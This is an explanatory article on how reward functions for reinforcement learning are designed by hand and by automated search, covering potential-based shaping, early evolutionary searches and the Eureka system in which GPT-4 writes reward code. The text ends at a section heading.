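# How machine-designed reward functions differ from human-written ones

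## Reward functions and the loops by which machines write them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns from numerical scores for its actions. The reward function is the rule that produces these scores. At each step it takes the state of the world and the agent's action and returns one number, and training changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total. Engineers usually write this rule by hand. Since about 2009 researchers have also used computers to search for good reward functions, and since 2023 they have had language models write and revise them as program code. Machine-designed rewards often look different from hand-written ones, and researchers disagree about how fundamental the difference is.

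### Opening a drawer

One example is FrankaCabinet, a task in NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Gym in which a robot arm has to open a drawer. At every step, the agent receives 23 numbers describing the arm and the cabinet and outputs 9 motor commands. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn those numbers into commands.

Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward, which Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, write in the standard way:

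J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. A learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) runs the policy, identifies which actions led to more reward than expected, makes those actions slightly more likely, and repeats. This cycle is the inner loop, and the reward function stays fixed throughout.

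Whoever sets the task also needs a way to judge the trained policy, and that measure is called its fitness. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system that has a language model write rewards, uses a binary measure for the drawer task, scoring 1 if the drawer has slid out past 0.39 metres and 0 if it has not. Training directly on that score is difficult because an untrained arm moves at random and almost never opens a drawer by accident. Nearly every attempt scores zero, so the score doesn't distinguish promising movements from useless ones. Designers therefore add shaping, which is extra reward for partial progress.

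The hand-written reward for FrankaCabinet is mostly shaping. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) reprints the code, which has six terms. In the table, d is the distance from the gripper to the handle and q is how far the drawer is open.

| Term | Formula | Behaviour it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | (1 / (1 + d²))², doubled when d ≤ 0.02 | bringing the gripper to the handle |
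| Rotation | half the sum of two signed, squared alignment scores | turning the gripper to match the handle |
| Around handle | 0.5 if one finger is above the handle and the other below, else 0 | getting into position to grip |
| Finger distance | (0.04 − upper gap) + (0.04 − lower gap), only when the fingers are around the handle | closing the fingers |
| Opening | q + q × (around-handle term) | pulling, and pulling with a grip |
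| Action penalty | sum of the squared motor commands, subtracted | moving gently |

The hand-written reward code multiplies each term by its own weight and adds up the results. It then adds a bonus of 0.5 once the drawer has moved 0.01, and further bonuses at 0.2 and 0.39 if the fingers are still around the handle. If either finger moves too far past the handle, the code returns −1 instead of the sum. The comment beside that line reads "prevent bad style in opening drawer". The fitness measure has no such penalty, so a policy that opens the drawer in bad style still has a fitness of 1.

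MotrixLab's *Franka Open Cabinet*, a version of the task for another simulator, lists its reward weights as numbers. The distance term is 10 × (1 − tanh(d / 0.1)), which is 10 at the handle and about 2.4 at ten centimetres away. Closing the gripper within 2.5 centimetres of the handle adds 100, and closing it anywhere else subtracts 20. The opening term is 20 × (e^q − 1), so pulling the drawer out by 0.3 metres adds only about 7, roughly a fourteenth of the reward for gripping the handle. A reader could not tell from these numbers alone that the goal is to open the drawer. Training can still work, because the arm can hold and pull at once and collect both rewards.

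Hand-written rewards for similar tasks resemble one another. *Text2Reward* (2023) includes an expert's reward function for a cabinet drawer task in a third simulator, ManiSkill2. That function also rewards reaching the handle, grasping it, turning the gripper and then moving the drawer. *Adaptive Compensation for Robotic Joint Failures Using Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains an arm with four of the six FrankaCabinet terms, including the 0.5 bonus for having fingers above and below the handle.

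### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

Shaping can change what the agent learns to do as well as how fast it learns. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. These bonuses are built from a potential Φ, which can be any function of the state, such as nearness to the handle. Each move from state s to state s′ adds the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over an episode the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs, since the first step contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), and only −Φ(s₀) is left if the potential is zero where the episode ends. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and their ranking does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for a bonus of any other form there is some environment in which adding it changes the best policy. The distance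 term in the drawer reward has another form. It rewards being near the handle at every step, so an arm that hovers there keeps collecting reward, whereas a potential-based bonus would reward the approach and take that reward back on retreat. Isaac Gym's reward for a four-legged walker called Ant comes closer, since it scores progress as the current potential minus the previous one, which is the 1999 formula with γ set to 1. The theorem makes rewards harder to compare, because two of them can give different numbers at every step and still rank all policies alike.

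### Where the numbers come from

No theory supplies the weights in a reward function. In *How to calculate the value of "reward_scale"*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asks how to set the six scales in the FrankaCabinet reward. Someone who had evidently worked on the task replies that the values are "generally decided by trial and error" and that these took quite a bit of tuning. Another participant says trial and error may work for two or three scales, but six seem to need another method.

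Most people in the field design rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) polled researchers and practitioners. According to Ma and colleagues' account of the survey, 92% said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called the results sub-optimal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same habit among people who train simulated cars. All eight sets of authors who described their process had written down a weighted sum, then changed the weights or the terms until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers at the centre of that study thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so most of this work is barely documented in print. The code sometimes contains evidence of it. Ma and colleagues reproduce an expert's reward for a block-pushing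 task that still has whole terms commented out, apparently left over from earlier attempts.

A human designer already works in a loop of proposing a reward, training a policy, looking at what it does and revising the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from Anthropic's fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, mentions that practitioners call this "graduate student descent". The human version has a known weakness. Booth and colleagues observed that experts tend to judge how good each action is on its own, while the learner maximises the sum of rewards over a whole episode.

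### The reward design problem

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto gave the task of finding a reward a formal statement, which Ma and colleagues adopt. It has four ingredients: a world M, with its states, actions and laws of motion; a set of candidate reward functions; a learning procedure A, which takes a reward function R and returns the policy it has trained under R; and a fitness function F, which gives any policy a score. The problem is to find

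R* = the R that maximises E[ F(A(R)) ]

The expectation accounts for chance in training, since the same reward can produce a good policy on one run and a poor one on another.

The formula scores only the trained policy, not the reward itself, so R need not resemble F, make sense to a reader or describe the task. A reward for some irrelevant-looking arm motion can be the best one if it helps PPO learn to open a drawer. The formula also includes the learning algorithm, A, so the best reward for one algorithm may not be the best for another, or even for the same algorithm with other settings. In Eureka's experiments, A was PPO with settings already tuned to suit the hand-written rewards.

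Evaluating a reward function also takes a lot of computation. The designer can query F but has no formula for how F responds to a change in R, so the only way to find out how good a reward is is to train a policy under it from start to finish. Any automatic method must therefore wrap an outer loop around the inner training loop: propose rewards, train a policy under each, measure fitness, keep the best rewards and propose again. Outer loops differ mainly in where the proposals come from.

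### Searching through small reward programs

The simplest outer loop is an exhaustive search over reward functions. Singh, Lewis and Barto used one in small grid worlds in their 2009 paper *Where Do Rewards Come From?* In one of these worlds, an agent moves between food and water and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its fitness is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The search tries every combination of numbers from a fixed list, trains agents from scratch under each, and keeps the reward function whose agents are fittest.

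Such a search will find the best reward on its list unless bad luck in training skews the results. But the list grows quickly. Ten permitted values for each of four situations make 10,000 reward functions. Ten values for each of the six weights in the drawer reward would make a million, and each would need a full training run.

Genetic programming samples a much larger space without trying every candidate. It stores each candidate as a small program in the form of a tree. A drawer reward, for example, might have a plus sign at the root, with the drawer's opening on one branch and a multiple of the gripper's distance on the other. The search starts with a population of random programs, measures the fitness of each, and lets the better ones produce offspring, either by swapping branches between two parents (crossover) or by randomly replacing a piece of one parent (mutation). It then selects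 the next generation and repeats. Bai and colleagues note that the method treats a program as data when varying it and as a program when scoring it. For rewards, scoring takes the most computation because running the program means training a policy on its output.

Scott Niekum, Andrew Barto and Lee Spector applied genetic programming to rewards in 2010, in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*. Ma and colleagues group that work with later evolutionary searches and describe them all as limited to adjusting parameters inside a supplied template. That seems to understate genetic programming, which can change which variables a reward contains and how it combines them. Its main weakness is that it changes programs at random. When a robot has to open a drawer, for example, an edit is no more likely to involve the drawer handle than the robot's elbow, so most of the new programs are useless.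 The search therefore needs short programs and environments that take little compute to simulate.

### Tuning the weights of a template

In another kind of outer loop, a person chooses the structure of the reward function and the machine searches only for the weights. Hao-Tien Lewis Chiang, Aleksandra Faust and colleagues at Google did this in 2019 under the name AutoRL, first for robot navigation and then for standard simulated bodies. An engineer writes the terms, as in the drawer table, without setting their weights. An optimiser proposes many sets of weights, and the inner loop trains a policy for each. The optimiser then uses a separate fitness measure, such as whether the robot reached its destination, to choose which weights to try next.

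Evolution strategies are a family of optimisers for continuous numbers like these. In the basic version, which Bai and colleagues describe, the algorithm starts with a best guess, here a vector of six weights, and draws a batch of random vectors around it. It scores the batch, moves the guess towards the few vectors that did best, and may widen or narrow the spread of the next draw. Elfwing and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, used a genetic algorithm to tune the weights of a potential-based shaping bonus. By the theorem of 1999, their search could therefore change how quickly the agent learned without changing its goal.

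Experiments in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* suggest that the numbers in a reward function can matter quite a lot on their own. The researchers trained ordinary policies on the task reward plus λ times the hand-written shaping reward, using different values of λ. Performance was sensitive to this single number in all three tasks they checked, including the drawer task.

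This kind of tuning can remove a term from the reward function by setting its weight to zero, but it cannot add a term the engineer left out, such as one for the fingers.

### A language model that writes the code

In Eureka, a language model proposes reward functions by writing free-form Python. An earlier system, L2R ("language to rewards"), also used language models to propose rewards, but limited them to reward primitives that people had already programmed. In the version of L2R that Ma and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, the entire reward for a running humanoid consists of three calls, which set a target torso height, a target speed and a heading.

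The loop starts from a task description, part of the simulator's source code, and a fitness function for scoring policies. The description is a single sentence, which for the drawer reads "To open the cabinet door". The source code is the part that computes the agent's observations, with any existing reward code removed. It shows the model which variables are available and their names, including the one for the position of the left finger. The prompt casts the model as a reward engineer and gives only general advice, such as passing terms through an exponential to keep them in a fixed range. It also requires the reward code to return every term separately alongside the total.

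1. The model, a March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, writes 16 reward functions independently of one another.
2. PPO trains one policy under each function that runs without error, and the fitness function scores the policies.
3. The loop keeps the reward with the highest fitness in the batch and drops the other 15. If it also beats the best reward of all earlier batches, it becomes the new record.
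4. A script writes a text summary of how training under the kept reward went. Ma and colleagues call this reward reflection.
5. The model receives the kept reward and the summary, and writes 16 new functions. The loop returns to step 2.

Each run ends after 5 such iterations. The researchers do 5 runs per task, each from a fresh start, in case one gets stuck on a mediocre idea. That makes at most 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 reward functions per task, and somewhat fewer training runs because some programs crash. The first batch is large partly to make it likely that at least one program works. If half of all programs failed, the chance of all 16 failing would be about 1 in 65,000, and in practice every task had at least one working program in its first batch.

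The summary in step 4 separates this loop from blind variation. The script records the value of every term at regular points during training, along with the fitness and the length of episodes, and lists the values with their maximum, mean and minimum. Fixed advice follows the list. It says to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero. If a term's value hardly moves, the advice is that PPO is failing to optimise it and that it should be rescaled, rewritten or removed. A term much larger than the others should be scaled down.

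One published log, for the running humanoid, shows the effect. The best reward of the second iteration added the exponential of forward speed to the exponential of torso height. During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to 204 while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 wrote that the height term had little influence, divided speed by 5 and height by 10 before taking the exponentials, and added a penalty for energy use. At the same speed and height, those divisions reduce the ratio between the two terms from about 62 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. Fitness, which is forward speed here, rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The fitness score alone would have shown that the reward was decent, but not which part to change. When Ma and colleagues removed the summary and reported only fitness, the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%.

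To save space, the prompt contains only the latest kept reward and its summary, so a lesson from the first iteration carries over only if the code still reflects it. Selection is also noisy. Each candidate gets a single training run, and with up to 400 candidates, the winner may have come first partly because its run was lucky. For the final comparison with the hand-written reward, Ma and colleagues therefore trained five new policies under each reward and averaged their results. Nobody recorded how many attempts went into the hand-written reward.

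Graphics processors made these loops practical by letting Isaac Gym simulate many copies of a robot in parallel. It trains policies up to a thousand times faster than older set-ups, so a Eureka run takes less than a day on a machine with eight A100 processors.

Many variants have followed, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reimplements 14 methods within one framework. CARD screens new rewards before training by checking whether they score earlier successful attempts above earlier failures. REvolve keeps a population of rewards where Eureka keeps one, and uses human preferences to measure success. RDA replaces the fitness function with a model that rates the robot's progress from images. The framework's Eureka configuration writes eight rewards at a time. In its log of a button-pressing task, all eight programs passed their checks, but after equal training the best one produced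 a policy that pressed the button 89% of the time and the worst produced a policy that never did.

### Three views of the difference

One view is that search finds rewards people would not write, because it keeps whatever raises fitness, whether or not a designer would expect it to help. Another is that machine rewards use the same variables and terms as human rewards, but with better-tuned numbers. A third is that a reward's strengths and flaws depend on the tasks, simulator, learner and fitness measure used to select it, rather than on who wrote it, so a person and a machine selecting under the same conditions should end up with rewards that have similar strengths and flaws.

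## The view that search finds rewards people would not write

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argued in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that directly rewarding an agent for what the designer wants, such as finding food, is often the wrong choice, though designers usually do it. In their framework, the fitness measure can itself serve as a reward function, which rewards the agent whenever its fitness rises. This "fitness reward" is one of the candidates in the outer loop's search, so the best candidate's expected fitness is always at least as high. If any other candidate does better, the best reward differs from the designer's goal. Whether one does better depends on the agent, particularly on how far it falls short of an ideal learner.

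### An agent that sees one step ahead

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left brings 1 unit of fitness and ends the episode. Going right brings nothing, but the next move brings 10 and ends the episode. The agent looks one step ahead and takes whichever move has the higher immediate reward. If the reward is fitness alone, the agent compares 1 with 0, goes left and finishes with a fitness of 1. If the designer adds a reward of 2 for first going right, the agent compares 1 with 2, goes right and then finishes with a fitness of 10, since the added 2 doesn't count towards fitness.

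| Agent | Reward function | Reward it sees on the left | Reward it sees on the right | Fitness it earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees one step | Fitness | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sees one step | Fitness, plus 2 for going right | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Sees both steps | Fitness | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Sees both steps | Fitness, plus 2 for going right | 1 | 12 | 10 |

A planner that sees both steps goes right in either case, so it doesn't need the bonus. The bonus could even harm it. If the agent could step back and go right again, a planner that sees far enough would repeat those moves forever, earning 2 each time and never taking the 10. The short-sighted agent would not get stuck this way, because after its first move it compares 10 with nothing. A reward that helps one agent could therefore harm another that has the same world and the same goal.

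Potential-based shaping would also work here, without the trap. A potential of 2 at the middle position adds 2 to the agent's reward on the way in and subtracts 2 on the way out, so 8 of the final 10 remains. But for some agents in the early experiments, no bonus of this kind is enough.

### Thirst

The hungry-thirsty world is the one with food and water, where an agent can't eat while it is thirsty. It has 36 squares, and walls with gaps in them divide it into four rooms. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and their positions change from one agent's life to the next. A meal relieves hunger for a single step. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step. Only hunger counts for fitness, so water adds nothing to it directly. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 reward functions on agents that lived for 75,000 steps, and this one won:

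| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many of the 3,240 rewards beat the best fitness reward, which depends on whether the agent is hungry but not on whether it is thirsty. All of these gave a hungry agent less reward when it was also thirsty. In the winning reward this penalty is 0.04, the difference between the two numbers in the top row, and performance peaked sharply at that value. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents drank so much that they ate too little. A person might well think of penalising thirst, but would find it harder to guess that the penalty should be 0.04.

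The minus signs in the top row encourage exploration because of how the learning algorithm, Q-learning, works. It keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state, and the estimates start close to zero. If every hungry step gives a small negative reward, the estimates for actions the agent has tried fall below zero. Untried actions then look better, so the agent explores. The minus signs are useful for this reason rather than because hunger is bad. A fitness reward that is positive for eating and exactly zero otherwise lacks this effect, and Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why it did very poorly.

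The bottom row looks stranger because an agent that has just eaten gets twice the reward if it is thirsty. This difference probably means nothing. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, so it gets the larger reward only if thirst returns on the same step, which happens at about one meal in ten. The agent can't influence this, so the larger reward just raises the average reward for a meal from 0.5 to 0.55.

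### Boxes

In the boxes world, the food is inside two closed boxes. A box the agent opens stays half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat on that step, before the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions under two conditions. In one, agents lived for 10,000 steps and every closed box had food in it. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account by Singh, Lewis and colleagues from 2010, lists the winning values for both.

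| State of the agent and the boxes | Food from the start | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one open and one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

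Both rewards favour opening a box, even if the agent gets no food from it. When food is available from the start, a hungry agent receives a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box. When food is delayed, it receives −0.01 for a half-open box and −0.05 in the other hungry states. Under the delayed-food reward, agents spent the first 10,000 steps running to empty boxes and opening them, while their fitness stayed at zero. When the food appeared, they immediately began eating at an almost constant rate. Agents given the fitness reward still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

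The winning reward also led agents to eat more effectively by running back and forth between the boxes. This works because an open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter than that. Agents under the fitness reward mostly waited beside one box. The higher reward for having both boxes open, 0.7 against 0.3, is hard to justify from the task description, which concerns only eating, but it makes sense given how quickly boxes close.

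Singh and colleagues compare the box-opening to play. They cite Harlow's 1950 work on rhesus monkeys, which spent hours on mechanical puzzles for no outside reward. They think evolution made such activities rewarding in themselves because the activities helped animals survive and reproduce. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom they quote, make a similar point about human desires. If people fully understood how the world works, evolution would have done best to make them care only about their number of descendants. Because people don't, it also helps if they value eating and sex. Evolution here faces the same problem as the designer in the two-door example.

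### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

In the ordinary boxes world, Q-learning would eventually find the best policy under the fitness reward too, if the agent lived long enough, so the better reward mostly saves time. In Singh and colleagues' foraging experiment, more time would not help the agent. The agent is a bird that lives on nine squares forming three dead-end corridors. A worm waits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see the worm until it reaches the right square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked. It builds a model of the world and can plan any number of steps ahead, but the model treats the bird's current observation as the complete state of the world. It therefore predicts food where the bird found food before.

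The researchers allowed rewards with two terms:

R = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, else 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state, so the second term is close to 1 if that was long ago and 0 if it was on the previous step. With β₂ = 0 this is the fitness reward. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for doing something not done recently. Over 10,000 steps, birds under the fitness reward ate 1.1 worms on average, because they got stuck revisiting places where their model predicted food. Birds that moved at random ate 60.5, and birds under the best reward ate 408.7.

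An agent trained on exactly what the designer wanted did worse than one that wasn't trained at all. Potential-based shaping couldn't have fixed this, because it leaves the best policy unchanged and its effect on a learner fades as learning goes on, while this agent, a bird, has to keep exploring for its whole life.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, generalized this by claiming that a good reward compensates for an agent's limits, such as a short planning horizon or a poor model. They conjectured that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a reward other than the designer's goal. To test the claim, they kept the three corridors but let the bird see the worm and limited how many steps ahead it could plan. In this world, the bird never needs to plan more than 8 steps ahead to reach a worm. They searched for the best reward at each planning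 depth from 0 to 9.

At planning depth 0 the bird acts at random, so no reward helps. At depth 8 or more it plans perfectly, and the fitness reward is already optimal. At depths in between, the reward for novelty helped a great deal. At some of them, a bird with the novelty reward did at least as well as a bird that had the fitness reward and could plan two steps further, so in this experiment, at least, a better reward made up for a shortage of computation.

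The best reward didn't always make up for all of an agent's limitations. Sorg and colleagues repeated the test with the bird that can't see the worm, over 200,000 steps, and compared it with an agent that keeps track of which corridors it has already checked. That agent ate about 115 worms per 1,000 steps. The bird with the best reward ate about 75 per 1,000 steps, and the bird with the fitness reward ate fewer than two worms in the entire run.

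Two other worlds contained an obstacle that the agent's model couldn't represent. In one, a dark room covered two squares that looked identical to the agent's location sensor. In the other, a fan blew the agent away from the worm, and the model couldn't link the wind to the worm's position. Under the fitness reward, the agent kept entering and leaving the dark room on the same side because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The search set weights for three reward terms: eating, the recent error of the agent's model, and a bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried. The table gives worms per 1,000 steps.

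| Reward function | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Fitness reward | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best found for the dark room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Best found for the fan | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Rounded weights (0.25, −1 and 0.05) | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Best agent that avoids the obstacle | 90.3 | 82.6 |

The penalty for model error has the largest weight in both winning rewards, nearly four times the weight on eating or more. It steers the agent away from places its model predicts poorly, so the agent takes a longer route. Sorg and colleagues had thought of this term before the search began and expected the sign of every weight, though someone who thought only about worms would be unlikely to write such a reward. They had no clear expectation about the exact values, but rounded weights did about as well, unlike the thirst penalty, whose exact value mattered a lot.

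Their last experiment used Acrobot, a standard test problem in which a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a line. The usual reward is −1 for every step until the arm succeeds. The best reward they found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1, and it helped at every resolution of the learner's value estimates except the coarsest. People had already used height as a reward for this arm.

### Evolved programs

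All of these searches chose numbers for terms that people had picked. Genetic programming isn't limited to those terms. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) describes the aim as finding a new problem that is easier to solve than the original but has a closely related solution. This is more ambitious than potential-based shaping, which keeps the original problem.

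Niekum applied PushGP, a genetic programming system whose programs can in principle express any computable function, to the hungry-thirsty world. The search scored each program across different placements of food and water. In the simplest version, programs received the same two inputs that Singh, Lewis and Barto had used, hunger and thirst. The evolved reward beat the best one from their exhaustive search because PushGP could produce values that weren't on their list. A second version added the agent's horizontal and vertical position, which made the space of programs much larger. The search lagged behind until about the tenth generation but ended with a slightly better reward.

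Niekum then added two or four inputs that were random whole numbers from 0 to 4. Evolution slowed only a little, which suggests that the search could discard them. This matters for the view that search finds unfamiliar rewards, because a search that can't discard irrelevant variables will be of little use on a robot with hundreds of them. But a test with two or four in a tiny world is weak evidence about hundreds. Niekum's two-page account reports how well the evolved rewards performed but doesn't print the programs, so a reader can't judge from it whether they look strange.

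The fuller study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), names three kinds of problem where such a search might be especially useful: varied environments, environments that change over time, and short agent lifetimes. W. Langdon, who keeps a bibliography of genetic programming, comments that the gains look slight, though statistically significant, in the unchanging world, and larger when the world changes or the agents die young. This fits the argument from limits, because an agent with plenty of time in a stable world can learn most of what it needs from the fitness reward.

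A later experiment used a search to choose among very simple rewards for the video game Pong. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, divided the screen into three zones: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle. Each reward function assigned 0 or 1 to each zone, and the agent received the value for the zone the ball was in, so there were eight possible functions. The search selected one for each of three goals.

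For winning at Pong, the search chose a reward for getting the ball past the opponent, much as a person would. For cooperating, which meant keeping the ball in play as long as possible, it chose a function that rewards the agent while the ball is between the paddles, which is the obvious choice, but also when the ball is behind the opponent and the rally is already over. This may help because it gives the agent a second reward for returning the ball. For losing, the search chose no reward at all. Muszyński and colleagues think that a person would probably not have chosen some of these rewards. The choice for losing is not very surprising, though, because an agent that gets no reward learns nothing and therefore loses. Several other rewards from which the agent failed to learn produced similar scores, and the procedure broke ties at random.

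### Eureka's results

The early experiments show that unfamiliar rewards can outperform familiar ones in small worlds with simple learners. It was hard to test whether this also happens in tasks that engineers care about until search could handle larger programs. In 2023, Ma and colleagues reported the best-known result of this kind. They used a version of GPT-4 that is much weaker than current models, so the scores show what the method could do at that time. They ran Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from Isaac Gym, including the drawer task, and 20 came from Dexterity, a benchmark in which a pair of robot hands performs tasks such as passing objects, opening a bottle or pouring from a kettle. On each task, they compared Eureka's reward with the expert's reference reward.

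According to the Eureka paper's abstract, Eureka beat the expert rewards on 83% of the tasks. The body of the paper reports that Eureka matched or beat them on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the abstract's figure seems to include ties.

The other headline figure is an average improvement of 52%. It comes from a scale that makes different tasks comparable:

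normalised score = (Eureka's fitness − fitness under the fitness reward) / |expert's fitness − fitness under the fitness reward|

A score of 0 means that Eureka's reward was no better than training directly on the fitness measure, and 1 means that it matched the expert's. An improvement of 52% corresponds to an average of 1.52. On a few tasks Eureka's score was far above everything else, so Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. This keeps those tasks from dominating the average, but it also means that no failure counts as worse than 0.

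Some evidence suggests that the search itself contributed to these results, and that the model didn't simply write good rewards at the first attempt. The first batch of rewards did worse than the experts' on average, but later iterations overtook them. The best reward from a single batch of 32 first attempts also did worse than the best from two rounds of 16, which used the same budget. Across the Dexterity tasks, policies learned from less experience on average with Eureka's rewards than with the experts', even though the PPO settings suited the experts' rewards. Ma and colleagues also ran the search for a running humanoid in another simulator, MuJoCo, which has a very different observation format. The resulting policy ran at 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the one trained on the official reward.

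Eureka also produced a policy that can spin a pen for many cycles in a row with Isaac Gym's Shadow Hand, a simulated five-fingered hand. The researchers replaced the cube the hand normally turns with a pen and left the physics unchanged. Eureka wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and PPO trained the policy on it. The researchers then trained the policy further, with the same reward, on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up one spin.

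Ma and colleagues call this the first demonstration of rapid pen spinning on such a hand, and they present pen spinning as a task that manual reward design had not been able to solve. All three policies in the experiment used Eureka's reward. The one that had only learned random orientations couldn't complete a single spin, and neither could the one that trained on the spinning sequence from the start. The comparison therefore shows that the order of training was essential, but not how a hand-written reward would have done with the same two stages.

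Ma and colleagues think human rewards are less likely to be close to optimal on difficult tasks, which leaves more room for a search to find something different and better. They base this partly on the finding that Eureka's rewards correlate less with the experts' on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative, but the policy trained with Eureka's reward did much better than the one trained with the expert's. They think those rewards reflect design principles that "may run counter to human intuition".

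Eureka's scores give this hypothesis mixed support. The largest gains came on the two-handed Dexterity tasks, as it predicts, but all five tasks on which Eureka fell short of the expert were also Dexterity tasks. In Sorg and colleagues' planning experiment, a better reward helped most when the agent was moderately limited and made no difference when the agent was too weak to use it. Similarly, some hard tasks may leave a lot of room for a better reward, while others may be beyond what PPO can learn under any reward the search is likely to find.

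## The view that machine rewards are human rewards, better tuned

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues started Eureka's loop from the human reward. In the two cases whose code they print, GPT-4 improved that reward almost entirely by changing its numbers. This suggests a more modest explanation for Eureka's scores, which is that people already know what to reward, and machines do better because they can try many more ways of weighting and scaling the same terms.

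### Starting from the human reward

For this experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the first iteration's best reward with the human reward, trained a policy under it, and gave GPT-4 its code and the usual training summary. The rest of the loop ran as before. They used several of the two-handed Dexterity tasks, chosen so that the gap between Eureka and the expert varied. On every task, starting from the human reward gave a better result than either the human reward or Eureka alone.

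The largest reported gain is on the Kettle task, in which two robot hands must pour from a kettle into a bucket. The policy succeeds if it brings the spout within 5 centimetres of the bucket. In the table, R is the total distance from the right hand's five fingers to the kettle's handle, L is the total distance from the left hand's fingers to the bucket's handle, and s is the distance from the spout to the bucket's handle.

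| Part of the reward | Human version | After one round of Eureka |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand penalty | R | 3 × (1 − e^(−0.1R)) |
| Left-hand penalty | L | 2 × (1 − e^(−0.1L)) |
| Pouring term, only if R and L are both below 0.7 | 0.5 − 2s | 5 × (1 − 2s) |
| Constant | 1 | none |
| Success rate | 11% | 91% |

The exponentials in the new version make little difference, because at most of the distances that occur in training, 1 − e^(−0.1R) is very close to 0.1R. The two penalties are therefore roughly 0.3R and 0.2L. The new reward does change the balance between the spout and the fingers. Moving the spout a centimetre closer now adds more than 30 times as much reward as moving one hand's fingers a centimetre closer in total, compared with twice as much under the human reward.

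The human version also has a flaw that a careful reader could find in the code. The pouring term switches on when both hands are in place, but it is negative if the spout is more than 25 centimetres from the bucket's handle, so taking hold while the spout is that far away lowers the reward. Changing the term's constant from 0.5 to 1 moves the limit to 50 centimetres.

In the other printed case, CatchUnderarm, the hands have to pass an object from one palm to the other. The human reward is e^(−10d − 0.2r), where d is the object's distance from its goal and r is the angle between its current and target orientations. The revised reward is e^(−12.5d − 0.1r), and the success rate rose from 33% to 64%. GPT-4 explained that the rotation term had barely changed during training, so it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance term alone. But the code halves the rotation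 coefficient and raises the distance coefficient by a quarter. This probably helped because the fitness measure for this task counts only distance. GPT-4's reasoning doesn't explain the gain, which could have come from trying a batch of edits and keeping the best one.

Ma and colleagues infer that designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. They argue that choosing variables is mostly common sense, while combining them takes experience with reinforcement learning. Results from their rebuilt version of L2R, an older system that assembles rewards from ready-made pieces, give some further support. Its pieces resembled the terms of the human rewards, but it added them up with equal weights. It did much worse than the human rewards on the more complex tasks and succeeded only 7% of the time on Kettle. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the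 limited range of rewards L2R can express, though the equal weights may have mattered as much.

Two printed examples of a single round can't show what happened over full searches, and GPT-4 may have added new terms to other human rewards later.

### A search that can only tune

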